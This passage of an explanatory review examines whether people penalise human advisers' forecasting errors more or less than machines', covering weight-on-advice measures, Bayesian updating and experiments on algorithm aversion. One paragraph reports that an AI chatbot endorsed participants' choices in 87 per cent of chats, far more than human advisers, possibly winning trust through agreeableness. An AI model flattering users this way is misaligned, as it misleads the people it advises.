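# When a human adviser's mistake costs more trust than the same mistake from a machine

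## What it means to penalise the same error differently

People who make forecasts often take advice from other people or from machines, such as statistical models or chatbots. Psychologists who study advice-taking want to know whether a mistake reduces trust in both kinds of adviser equally. Suppose a hospital manager needs to know what share of the beds will be full next Monday. A ward planner and a computer program, working separately, both forecast 85 per cent. On Monday 65 per cent of the beds are full, so both forecasts miss by 20 points. A week later the manager asks both again, and relies less on the planner than on the program.

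A manager who relies less on a human planner than on a machine after both make the same mistake may have penalised the planner more, or may have relied less on the planner all along. In the second case, the mistake didn't change the difference in reliance. The best-known experiments on people found a heavier penalty for machines, and some later ones found the reverse. In an experiment where GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained on text), combined the forecasts in place of a person, the researchers reported a heavier penalty for the human. To compare these results, we need a measure of reliance and need to know when the researchers took it in each experiment.

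### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard procedure is the judge-adviser system. A participant, called the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. The judge often earns a bonus if the second estimate is accurate.

The usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, write it as

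weight on advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose the hospital manager first guesses 50 per cent, sees a forecast of 80 and settles on 59. The manager has moved 9 points out of a possible 30, so the weight is 9/30, or 0.30. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright. The final estimate is also a weighted average of the first guess and the forecast: 0.70 × 50 + 0.30 × 80 = 59.

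Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, use a slightly different formula. They take the same ratio without the absolute values, then reset any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The two versions give the same weight when the judge's final estimate falls between the first estimate and the advice, but they differ when the judge moves away from the advice. A manager who starts at 50, sees advice of 80 and then drops to 41 gets a weight of 0.30 under the absolute formula and 0 under the other. This matters for research on errors because a judge who has just watched a source fail has some reason to move away from its advice.

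People give their own first guess extra weight whoever is advising them, so a low weight on a machine's advice is not in itself a sign of distrust in machines. A judge who receives advice from one randomly chosen peer should generally average the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.50. Logg and her co-authors note that people in earlier studies moved only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice on average, even when the adviser was human.

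The weight also depends on the judge's first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which judges gave less weight to advice very close to or very far from their first estimate than to advice in between. This distance is separate from the size of the error, which is the distance between the advice and the true value. An 80 per cent forecast that turns out 20 points too high is 30 points from a judge who began at 50 and 5 points from one who began at 75. Those two judges may treat it differently for reasons unrelated to who made it. If the judge's first estimate equals the advice, the weight for that round is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

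### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

People can give two sources different weight in three ways. A baseline gap is a difference in weight when neither source has just erred. A penalty gap is a difference in how much weight the sources lose for an error of the same size. A recovery gap is a difference in how fast they regain weight once they give good advice again. The patterns below use invented numbers. In each one, both sources make the same 20-point error and then give the same run of good forecasts.

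| Pattern | Source | Before the error | Just after it | After good forecasts | Lost | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gap only | Human | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Machine | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty gap only | Human | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Machine | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Recovery gap only | Human | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
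| | Machine | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a baseline gap only, the human has the lower weight throughout, but the error lowers each weight by exactly 0.10. A researcher who measured reliance only after the error would record 0.20 for the human and 0.40 for the machine, and could wrongly conclude that the judge had penalised the human more. That difference is even larger than the one in the penalty-gap rows (0.20 for the human and 0.30 for the machine), where the human did lose more. Measuring only after the error can also hide a larger penalty for the machine. If the machine falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and the human from 0.30 to 0.25, the machine has lost far more, although the judge still relies on it more.

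Whether two penalties are equal can depend on the scale. In the baseline rows, the human and the machine each lose 0.10, but that is a third of the human's starting weight of 0.30 and only a fifth of the machine's 0.50. Arithmetic alone doesn't determine which scale is right, so a study that compares penalties between sources with unequal starting weights should report both the absolute and the proportional loss. The problem is worst near zero, since a source with a weight of 0.05 has almost nothing left to lose. It disappears when the two sources start with equal weights.

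A steep fall in trust followed by a slow recovery is also not enough to show a penalty gap. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that judges form a view of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If that holds for advisers in general, both the planner and the program will lose trust more easily than they regain it, and the penalty gap is whatever difference remains between them.

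### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means relying on a machine less than on a human whose advice is no better, especially after seeing the machine err. The term became common after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even when it had beaten the human. Algorithm appreciation means relying on advice more when it is said to come from a machine. The two terms mostly describe different situations. In the 2015 experiments, aversion came after people had seen errors, while the main evidence for appreciation comes from people who had seen none.

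That evidence comes from 2019 work by Logg and her co-authors. They averaged earlier participants' answers to produce advice that they could truthfully attribute to either an algorithm or a group of people, since an average is a simple algorithm that combines people's answers. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Those who believed the figure came from an algorithm gave the advice an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people.

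The difference persisted when the task depended more on taste. When forecasting songs' ranks on the *Billboard* chart, participants gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it came from an algorithm and 0.21 if it came from people. When predicting how attractive or funny one stranger would find another, they gave weights of 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mostly through a society for the study of judgement, to predict the second result, and on average they expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight.

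People's choices between sources favoured algorithms, as did the weight they gave to advice. In an experiment on ranking US states by airline passengers, 88 per cent of participants staked their bonus on a statistical model when the alternative was another participant's estimate. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 per cent chose the model. An exception was a group of 70 US national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm. Lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm, and their forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm.

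All of these are baseline gaps, because nobody in the experiments learned how accurate the advice had been before deciding how far to follow it. Logg and her co-authors acknowledge this and point out that their results fit with those from 2015, when participants who had seen no track record either preferred the model or were indifferent. The same person can give a machine's advice a high weight at the start and cut it sharply after seeing one error. The human adviser was also usually an anonymous participant or a crowd of them, so we can infer little about whether people would prefer the algorithm to an experienced ward planner.

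Later writers define "aversion" in different ways. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, define it as a preference for humans over algorithms, with no mention of errors. They also complain that the field has no shared understanding of what "aversion" and "appreciation" mean or how to measure them. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, use "aversion" to mean judging an algorithm's mistake more harshly than an identical human one. A baseline gap is therefore enough to show aversion under the first definition but irrelevant under the second.

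An average preference for humans or AI does not measure how much trust either loses when it errs. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.21. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.) They argue that this resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment.

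### How people rate the two now

Most of this evidence predates chatbots that can hold a conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment with 572 people about how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between oneself and a malaria charity. Some participants discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a control group got no advice. On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (5.64 against 4.35, *d* = 0.92) and much more rational (5.82 against 4.45, *d* = 0.98).

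The differences in stated trust did not carry over into behaviour. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. It therefore helps to distinguish stated trust, which people report, from revealed trust, which shows in their choices or the weight they give to advice. A person can call an adviser trustworthy and then do what they had already planned. Donations may have been similar partly because both kinds of adviser recommended about £36 when they named a sum.

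The experiment is good evidence about how people now regard the two sources, but the two groups did not receive the same advice. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human adviser 64.5. The AI also endorsed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of chats, against 47 per cent for the humans. Participants may have liked the longer and more agreeable answers, whoever wrote them. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) suggests that the label alone can favour the human. It kept the style of advice constant and varied the displayed source. Readers rated the AI's advice higher when it was labelled "Expert" than when it had no label (*d* = 0.47 for overall quality), though an expert is a more flattering comparison than a stranger in a chat window.

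Neither experiment provides direct evidence of how people penalise an adviser's errors. The question in the chat experiment was how much to give to charity, which has no correct answer, so no adviser could be shown to be wrong.

### What would show that a human's mistake costs more

Return to the hospital. To show that the planner's error cost more than the program's, a researcher could recruit two groups of managers and give both the same series of forecasts with the same outcomes. One group would read that the forecasts came from a planner, the other that they came from a program. This is a label swap: the advice and its record stay fixed and only the name of the source changes. After several good forecasts comes the 20-point miss, and then more good ones. The researcher would record the weight on advice in every round and compute

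penalty gap = (human weight before − human weight after) − (machine weight before − machine weight after)

With the penalty-gap numbers in the table, this is (0.40 − 0.20) − (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.10. A positive result means the human lost more.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation. The errors have to be equal because a larger miss is a better reason to lose trust. The records have to be equal because one miss after fifty good forecasts is weaker evidence of incompetence than one miss after two good ones. If anything besides the label differs, such as the length or tone of the advice, the comparison has the same problem as the donation chats. Without a measurement before the error, a gap that already existed can be mistaken for a penalty. It would also help to run both labels without any error, since weights can change from round to round for other reasons, such as boredom or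 growing confidence in one's own guesses.

Leffrang and colleagues came close to this design. They had 87 participants forecast river levels over ten rounds with advice from either "an algorithm" or "a human expert". Both groups received identical figures and saw the same past average error, and the bad forecast came in the first round. The change in the weight participants gave the advice from that round to the next differed between the labels by only 0.007. But the standard error was 0.137, so the data are still compatible with a true gap of about a quarter of a point in either direction, which is large relative to the average weight of 0.36 across the whole experiment. By the tenth round the algorithm had regained more weight than the expert, which is a recovery gap. The "before" measurement is harder to interpret because the bad forecast came first, so participants had no earlier run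 of good advice on which to base their starting weight.

Changing only the label on a forecast, from "planner" to "program", would show that the label changed the penalty, but not whether the manager was wrong to let it. The label carries information about how the next forecast will be made. A manager who expects a program to repeat its mistake, or a planner to learn from it, may have a reason to penalise the same 20-point error differently.

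## Theory: when the same error should cost two advisers different amounts

If the hospital manager cares only about accuracy, the amount of trust an adviser should lose after an error depends on what the manager believed about the adviser beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, determines that amount.

### The evidence behind a belief

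To keep the arithmetic simple, count a forecast as right if it falls within 5 points of the true figure and as wrong otherwise. The manager thinks the planner and the program are each 80 per cent likely to be right. But the planner is new, and the manager's opinion rests on the equivalent of ten forecasts, eight right and two wrong. The opinion of the program rests on a hundred, 80 right and 20 wrong. Statisticians write these beliefs as Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20). Someone with a Beta(a, b) belief expects the next forecast to be right with probability a/(a + b), then adds 1 to a if it is right or 1 to b if it is wrong. After one error from each source, the manager's estimates are

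planner: 8/(8 + 3) = 72.7 per cent

program: 80/(80 + 21) = 79.2 per cent

The planner loses 7.3 points and the program loses 0.8. The manager applied the same rule to both, and the difference comes entirely from having less evidence about the planner. If the planner were a veteran and the program newly installed, the program would lose more.

This reasoning partly explains two stories that Dietvorst and colleagues use to introduce algorithm aversion. A driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic, gets to work 20 minutes late and learns that the traffic was not so bad. Most people would shrug this off, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made the same mistake. Drivers have years of experience of their own judgement and may have little of the GPS's. If so, the same mistake should change their opinion of the GPS more.

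Researchers use the Beta model as a benchmark for real people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) applies it to beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Its fallback assumption gives a starting belief the weight of ten past answers, the same weight as the planner's here. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI in the right direction, but by only 0.52 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If people scale down their response to humans and machines by the same fraction, the planner's penalty would still be about nine times the program's. The experiment doesn't show whether the fraction is the same, because participants judged only an AI.

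A high estimate of an adviser's accuracy can also fall sharply after one error. Suppose the manager thinks the program is 90 per cent likely to be perfect and 10 per cent likely to have a fault that makes it right only half the time. The manager then expects it to be right with probability 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 95 per cent. A perfect program never misses, so after one miss the manager knows this one has the fault, and the estimate drops to 50 per cent. It would drop to 50 even if the manager had been 99.9 per cent sure that the program was perfect. The estimate for the new planner falls only from 80 to 72.7 per cent after a miss, so a manager who follows Bayes' rule can end up trusting the program less than the planner despite having trusted it more at first.

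### Why the size of the error matters

Counting forecasts as right or wrong treats a miss of 6 points like a miss of 60. To take size into account, suppose an adviser is either good or poor. Errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 points for a good adviser and 20 for a poor one. Bayes' rule then says

odds of "good" after the error = odds before × (likelihood of the error from a good adviser / likelihood from a poor one)

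For an error of e points, the ratio in brackets is 4 × exp(−0.01875 × e²). The table shows how this ratio changes the confidence of a manager who was 90 per cent sure that the adviser was good, and of one who was 99 per cent sure.

| Error (points) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "good", from 90% | Belief in "good", from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 85% | 98% |
| 15 | 0.059 | 35% | 85% |
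| 20 | 0.002 | 2% | 18% |

Any error smaller than about 9 points raises the manager's opinion of the adviser, since a poor adviser rarely comes so close. Larger errors lower it, slightly at first and then sharply. An adviser with a strong reputation loses a lot of trust only after an extreme error. The manager who began 90 per cent sure that the adviser was good falls below 50 per cent at an error of about 14 points, and the one who began 99 per cent sure does so at about 18. A 15-point error therefore lowers the first manager's belief by 55 percentage points and the second's by 14.

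The choice of scale matters here too. On the odds scale, a 15-point error penalises both advisers equally, dividing the odds by 17. For errors above about 21 points, the more trusted adviser loses more percentage points because it started higher. The likely size of the next error should matter most to the manager. Measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, this rises after the 15-point miss from 7.9 to 16.4 points for the adviser who started at 90 per cent, and from 5.4 to 8.9 for the one who started at 99. The best weight to put on the advice also depends on the manager's own accuracy and on whether the manager and adviser tend to miss in the same direction.

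It is uncertain whether people's trust drops suddenly in this way. Chicago Booth describes research that found people become less sensitive to additional error as errors grow. Decision-makers who don't yet know the true figure could also apply the model to the gap between the advice and their own guess, and discount advice that seems too far off. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, asked 89 people to judge the proportions of two colours in a display, with recommendations from a machine. Some participants doubted distant recommendations and others doubted themselves, but most were best described as simply averaging the recommendation with their own judgement, however far apart the two were.

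Task difficulty matters for a similar reason. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicts that people will reduce their use of an AI more after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones, because errors on easy tasks are more surprising. Suppose a good adviser fails 1 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, while a poor adviser fails 20 per cent and 60 per cent. A manager who is 90 per cent sure that an adviser is good should be only 31 per cent sure after a failure on an easy task, but still 86 per cent sure after a failure on a hard one. Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for programs, so a manager who judges a program by human standards of difficulty will lose too much trust in it after some errors.

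### Expecting machines to be perfect

Given a manager's beliefs, Bayes' rule determines how much trust the manager should lose after an error. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what people believe about machines. In 2002, Dzindolet and her colleagues argued that people expect automated aids to perform almost perfectly. Their participants judged whether photographs contained a camouflaged soldier and could then use either their own answer or the aid's. Love and colleagues recount that participants preferred their own judgement even though the aid was more accurate.

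If people do expect perfection, the first visible error should cause most of the loss of trust, as it did with the program that the manager thought was probably perfect. Even a small error should reduce trust. Telling people the machine's error rate in advance should remove most of the effect, because nobody who believes the figure can still expect perfection.

*Robophobia* argues that the public holds self-driving cars to this standard. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area, the governor of Arizona shut down the company's programme. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year and led to no comparable policy change. But these totals are a poor guide to how the governor should have reacted. Human drivers cover far more miles, and their death rate was already well known, so another fatal crash reveals little about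 them. One death in a small trial could reasonably change opinion much more. To show that the governor overreacted, Woods would need to compare deaths per mile and say how uncertain the trial's figure was.

On a related account, trust falls when an adviser does worse than people expected, and machines lose more trust because people expect more of them. This also applies to humans, so a consultant with an excellent reputation should lose as much trust as a program that people expected to do equally well. A program they expected little of should lose hardly any.

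This is consistent with the table above, in which a strong reputation protected the adviser. Reputation there meant how sure the manager was that the adviser was good, which softens the penalty for an error. The penalty becomes harsher when the manager expects a good adviser's errors to be smaller. Suppose the manager is 99 per cent sure that a program is good, but now thinks that a good program's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5. A 10-point miss, which left the belief at 98 per cent before, now cuts it to less than 1 per cent.

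The experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* count against the simplest version of the disappointment account. Participants chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning about previous errors. They did not abandon the AI merely because it had done worse than they expected, or when they learned that it had made the same error as the human. The researchers attribute this to participants "quite rationally updating" their view of which forecaster was more competent. On that reading, people care more about how the AI compares with the alternative than about whether it meets their expectations.

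### Believing that only humans learn

Another explanation is that advisers may differ in whether they learn from a mistake. If the planner will learn from it and the program won't, the same mistake is a stronger reason to expect errors in the program's future forecasts. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, participants thought humans were much better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, although they thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. Their belief about learning is correct for a fixed formula but can be wrong for a system that its developers retrain on new data.

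*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this account with 452 people who played the manager of a call centre. Participants forecast the number of calls on a given day, using facts such as the weekday and recent sales. They made eight practice forecasts and then a ninth that determined their bonus. Some received an adviser's forecasts throughout practice and saw the true figure each time. Others practised alone and received the adviser's forecast only in the ninth round. The researchers called the adviser either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software", and the two gave identical forecasts.

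In one version the adviser's errors stayed at around 5 or 6 per cent and ended at 4.5. In the other they began at 12 per cent and fell every round to almost the same level. The improving adviser's average error was slightly higher, at 6.3 per cent against 5.5. The researchers computed the weight on advice in the ninth round with the same ratio as Logg and her co-authors, but kept values below 0 and above 1.

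| Adviser | No advice during practice | Saw advice with steady errors | Saw advice with shrinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry Expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Prediction Software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Seeing the steady errors was associated with a weight 0.35 lower for the software and 0.06 higher for the expert. The penalty gap is therefore (0.58 − 0.64) − (0.75 − 0.40) = −0.41, with a standard error of 0.18. The negative sign means the machine lost more. The "before" and "after" weights come from different people, and the "after" group had seen eight imperfect forecasts, so the gap reflects a whole record of errors. The direct comparison after steady errors, 0.64 against 0.40, was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

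When the software's errors shrank, participants gave it a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.40, and Berger and colleagues found no significant difference from the expert. This fits the idea that people had assumed software doesn't learn and then saw that it does. The expert's weight was lower with shrinking errors than with steady ones, which counts against the alternative explanation that participants extended the downward trend and expected an even better ninth forecast from either adviser. The researchers checked whether people noticed the learning in a separate pretest, not in the experiment itself, so it is still an inference that this belief changed the weight.

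Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, also found in experiments with 905 people that preference for humans over AI fell when both showed improvement. This happened in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Even if neither adviser learns, a machine's error may be more likely to recur than a human planner's. A program given the same inputs will often produce the same output, so its error may reveal a fault that will still be there next week, while the planner's may have come from a temporary lapse.

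Suppose every error is the sum of a constant bias and a chance component that changes each week. For the planner, the manager thinks biases have a standard deviation of 5 points and chance errors one of 15. For the program, the figures are reversed. Both advisers' errors then have the same overall spread, about 16 points. When each forecasts 20 points too high, the manager should use Bayes' rule and attribute to bias a share of the error equal to bias's share of the total variance. That share is 25/250 for the planner and 225/250 for the program, so the manager should expect the planner's next forecast to be 2 points too high and the program's 18.

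A manager who must use each forecast unadjusted should now prefer the planner, but one who can adjust the forecasts should prefer the program, because a predictable error is easy to correct. Once the manager subtracts the expected bias, the typical remaining error is about 7 points for the program and 16 for the planner. So if machine errors repeat, that justifies a heavier penalty only when the decision-maker can't correct for them.

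Such a correction can also look like distrust. Suppose the manager first guesses 60 per cent, sees the program forecast 85, subtracts 18 from it and answers 67. The weight on advice is 7/25, or 0.28, although the manager has relied entirely on the program.

It isn't clear that people expect machines to repeat their failures more than humans do. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and showed each of them 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. Depending on the group, the records supposedly came from an AI predicting share prices, a human doing the same, or dice rolls. After each record, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. In a regression on the 810 people kept for analysis, the odds of counting on a success after a record of mostly failures were about 17 per cent lower for the human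 than for the AI.

We'd expect the opposite if people thought that only machine errors persist. But the effect is modest and depends on the analysis. Herold and colleagues also measured how much more often each person counted on success after mostly successful records than after mostly failed ones. The average difference was 0.61 for humans, 0.56 for AI and only 0.30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was not statistically significant. People treated both the human and the AI as having some lasting skill.

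### Forgiving humans

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) use "asymmetrical forgiveness" to mean a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. They list it among five mechanisms behind algorithm aversion, alongside a desire for agency, moral or emotional reactions, a belief that some experts have unique knowledge, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. The term describes this difference in reactions, which they attribute to people accepting mistakes as part of being human and knowing that even the best doctors and lawyers sometimes err.

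They add that people may forgive partly because they have to. A patient whose doctor misdiagnosed one illness will need a doctor again for the next. If so, stated and revealed trust would differ, because a patient with nowhere else to go may return to a doctor whom they now rate poorly. People would also forgive humans less when another human is easy to find, and machines more when there is no alternative to the machine. Custom may matter too, since people can blame an adviser for departing from normal practice as well as for being wrong.

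Decision-makers may also worry about how their choice makes them look. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a worker who follows an algorithm reveals doubt about their own ability. To protect their reputation, the worker sometimes overrides the algorithm even when their own information is less accurate, and does so more when the algorithm's quality is more uncertain. This is rational for the worker but makes the forecasts worse. A ward manager who drops the program after a public error might also be protecting their reputation.

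### When a penalty gap is irrational

A single unequal penalty is therefore weak evidence of bias. The manager may have had less evidence about one source, expected it to be more precise, or thought its errors more likely to recur. We can separate these beliefs from a dislike of the source by giving the manager so much information that prior beliefs hardly matter.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, gives this idea a formal basis, adapting a model that Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg built to study gender discrimination. An evaluator judges a piece of work from a human or an algorithm, using a prior belief about how good each kind of worker is and some imperfect information about the work itself. The difference in the evaluator's judgement is

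gap = [p/(p + s)] × (believed human quality − believed machine quality) + (dislike of machines − dislike of humans)

Here p is the precision (1 divided by the variance) of the prior belief about quality, and s is the precision of the new information. Suppose the evaluator believes humans are 10 points better and also has a 2-point dislike of machines. If p and s are both 1, the gap is 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 points. If s rises to 9, the gap falls to 3 points. With perfect information, only the 2 points of dislike remain.

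Antoniou found no baseline gap of the kind the model describes. In the experiment, 349 people judged answers to economic questions. Some read that the answers came from economists, some that they came from AI chatbots, and a control group read nothing about the source. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to economists, whether the questions required calculation or judgement.

The gap between the penalties also shrinks with experience. If the hospital manager sees another 1,000 forecasts from each source, and 800 from each are right, the belief about the planner goes from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(808, 202), and the belief about the program from Beta(80, 20) to Beta(880, 220). One more error then lowers the planner from 80 to 79.92 per cent and the program from 80 to 79.93, so the original gap of 6.5 points between the penalties almost disappears. After seeing the program miss 200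 times, the manager also can't still think it is perfect.

The two records need to match in more than their totals, because a manager might think that a software update has changed the program, or that the planner learns from every miss, and either belief would justify giving extra weight to the latest error. The records should match forecast by forecast, including the size and direction of the errors and the difficulty of each week, and should contain enough past errors to show what each source did after making one. The manager should know that neither source has changed since. The manager should also decide in private, with the same alternatives available in both cases, so that neither reputation nor necessity affects the decision.

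The manager also has to learn from the record how accurate each source is. idw, a German science news service, quotes Professor de Véricourt as suggesting that people may fail to learn how to use a machine well when they see only whether its predictions were correct, and so may override algorithms without inherently mistrusting them. Before introducing the new error, a researcher should therefore ask the manager how accurate each source is. If the manager gives the same figure for both, expects the same future errors from both, and still cuts the planner's weight by 0.20 and the program's by 0.10 after the same miss, differences in accuracy can't justify the gap.

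## Experiments in which people rely on an adviser after seeing it err

Experiments on people usually control for only some of what the hospital manager might believe about the planner and the program. In the best-known series, from 2015, the human made larger errors than the machine, and in most of the studies the human was the participant. Later researchers had both advisers make the same errors and got less consistent results.

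### Betting on a person or a model

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read facts about a former applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast that person's percentile among classmates on a measure of success. A statistical model made a forecast from the same facts. In the other two studies, participants forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers.

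The researchers first split participants into four groups. One saw the human's forecasts with the true answers, one saw the model's forecasts with the true answers, one saw both sets of forecasts with the true answers, and a control group saw no forecasts. This stage lasted 15 rounds when the forecasts were about applicants and 10 when they were about states. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the human's next forecasts or the model's. In the first study, the choice covered ten forecasts, each worth $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth, and participants couldn't switch between rounds.

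In Studies 1, 2, 3a and 3b, the participants themselves were the human forecasters. In Study 4, the human forecaster was someone who had taken part in Study 1, so participants chose between two outside forecasters. Study 2 had no comparison group because everyone saw both forecasters.

| Study | Task | Participants | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in confidence in the model | Fall in confidence in the human |
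|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicants | 361 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Applicants | 206 | 22.6 | 29.1 | – | – |
| 3a | States | 410 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3b | States | 1,036 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | Applicants | 354 | 23.1 | 26.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Errors are measured in percentiles for applicants and in ranks for states. The human's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's for applicants and 90 to 97 per cent larger for states. The last two columns compare confidence, rated from 1 to 5, between participants who had seen a forecaster's results and those who hadn't.

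In all four studies with a comparison group, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83 per cent of whom had seen the model beat the human. When the researchers counted only participants who had seen the model win, the effect remained significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in 3a (p = 0.11). Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly reduce bets on the human in any study.

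Participants who switch their bet from the model to the human may trust the model less or the human more, so the bet alone can't show how much trust each forecaster lost. In Study 2, some participants earned $1 for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result, an easy target. They bet on the model less often than participants with stricter payment rules. They were about as confident in the model as the others were (2.84 against 2.73), but more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67).

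### How much trust each forecaster lost

The confidence ratings are more useful because participants rated each forecaster separately. Seeing the model's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, whereas seeing the human's forecasts significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4.

Study 4 was the only study in which the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. People may be reluctant to think badly of their own judgement, so the steady self-confidence in the other studies is weak evidence of how people treat a human adviser. In Study 4, confidence fell by 0.43 points for the model and 0.18 for the human. The penalty gap is therefore 0.18 − 0.43 = −0.25 points, a larger loss for the model. Dietvorst and colleagues tested each fall separately and did not report a test of the difference between them. The human's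 errors were also larger than the model's, which should have lowered confidence in the human more.

Whether the model's penalty was heavier can also depend on whether the drop is measured in states or as a percentage. In Study 3b, participants estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank perfectly. The control group expected 30.4 from the model and 16.7 from themselves. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15.2 from the model, and people who had seen only their own expected 8.4 from themselves. These estimates were lower than the control group's by 15.2 states for the model and 8.3 for the human, but both drops were about 50%. Some of the human's drop may have come from learning that the task was hard, because participants who saw only the model's forecasts also expected less of themselves (9.1 states) than the control group did.

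In Study 4, participants' estimates of how often each forecaster came within 5 percentiles fell from 53 to 38 per cent for the model and from 45 to 37 per cent for the human. The model's fall was larger both in percentage points and as a share of its starting figure (29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the human).

Participants had good reason to lower both estimates. Judging by the bonuses, the model came within 5 percentiles about 18 per cent of the time and the human about 14 per cent. People who had watched the model still thought it was roughly twice as accurate as it was. But they were wrong to bet on the human afterwards, because the model was still the better forecaster. In Study 4, choosing the human cost participants an average of about 40 cents of the $1.79 they would have earned with the model's forecasts.

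Neither confidence nor the expectation that machines should be perfect fully explains those bets. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. In Study 3b, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 63 per cent of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had.

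### Equal errors from a human and a machine

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion: When is advice from automation discounted?*, compared how people used forecasting advice from humans and from automation. Participants did not use human advice more in general. After receiving the same bad advice, however, they reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice, which indicates a larger loss of revealed trust in the automation. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, even though they had no relationship with either.

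People had no general preference for either source, so it is hard to attribute the machine's larger loss of trust to higher initial trust. The feeling of similarity suggests that people may excuse an error more easily when they can imagine making it themselves, but the association doesn't show that similarity caused the difference.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, found a much smaller gap. Their participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw advice and estimated again. The advice supposedly came from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people, so the study compared a machine with a crowd. In the first two experiments the advice was always correct. In the third it was correct for half the photographs and twice the true number for the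 other half.

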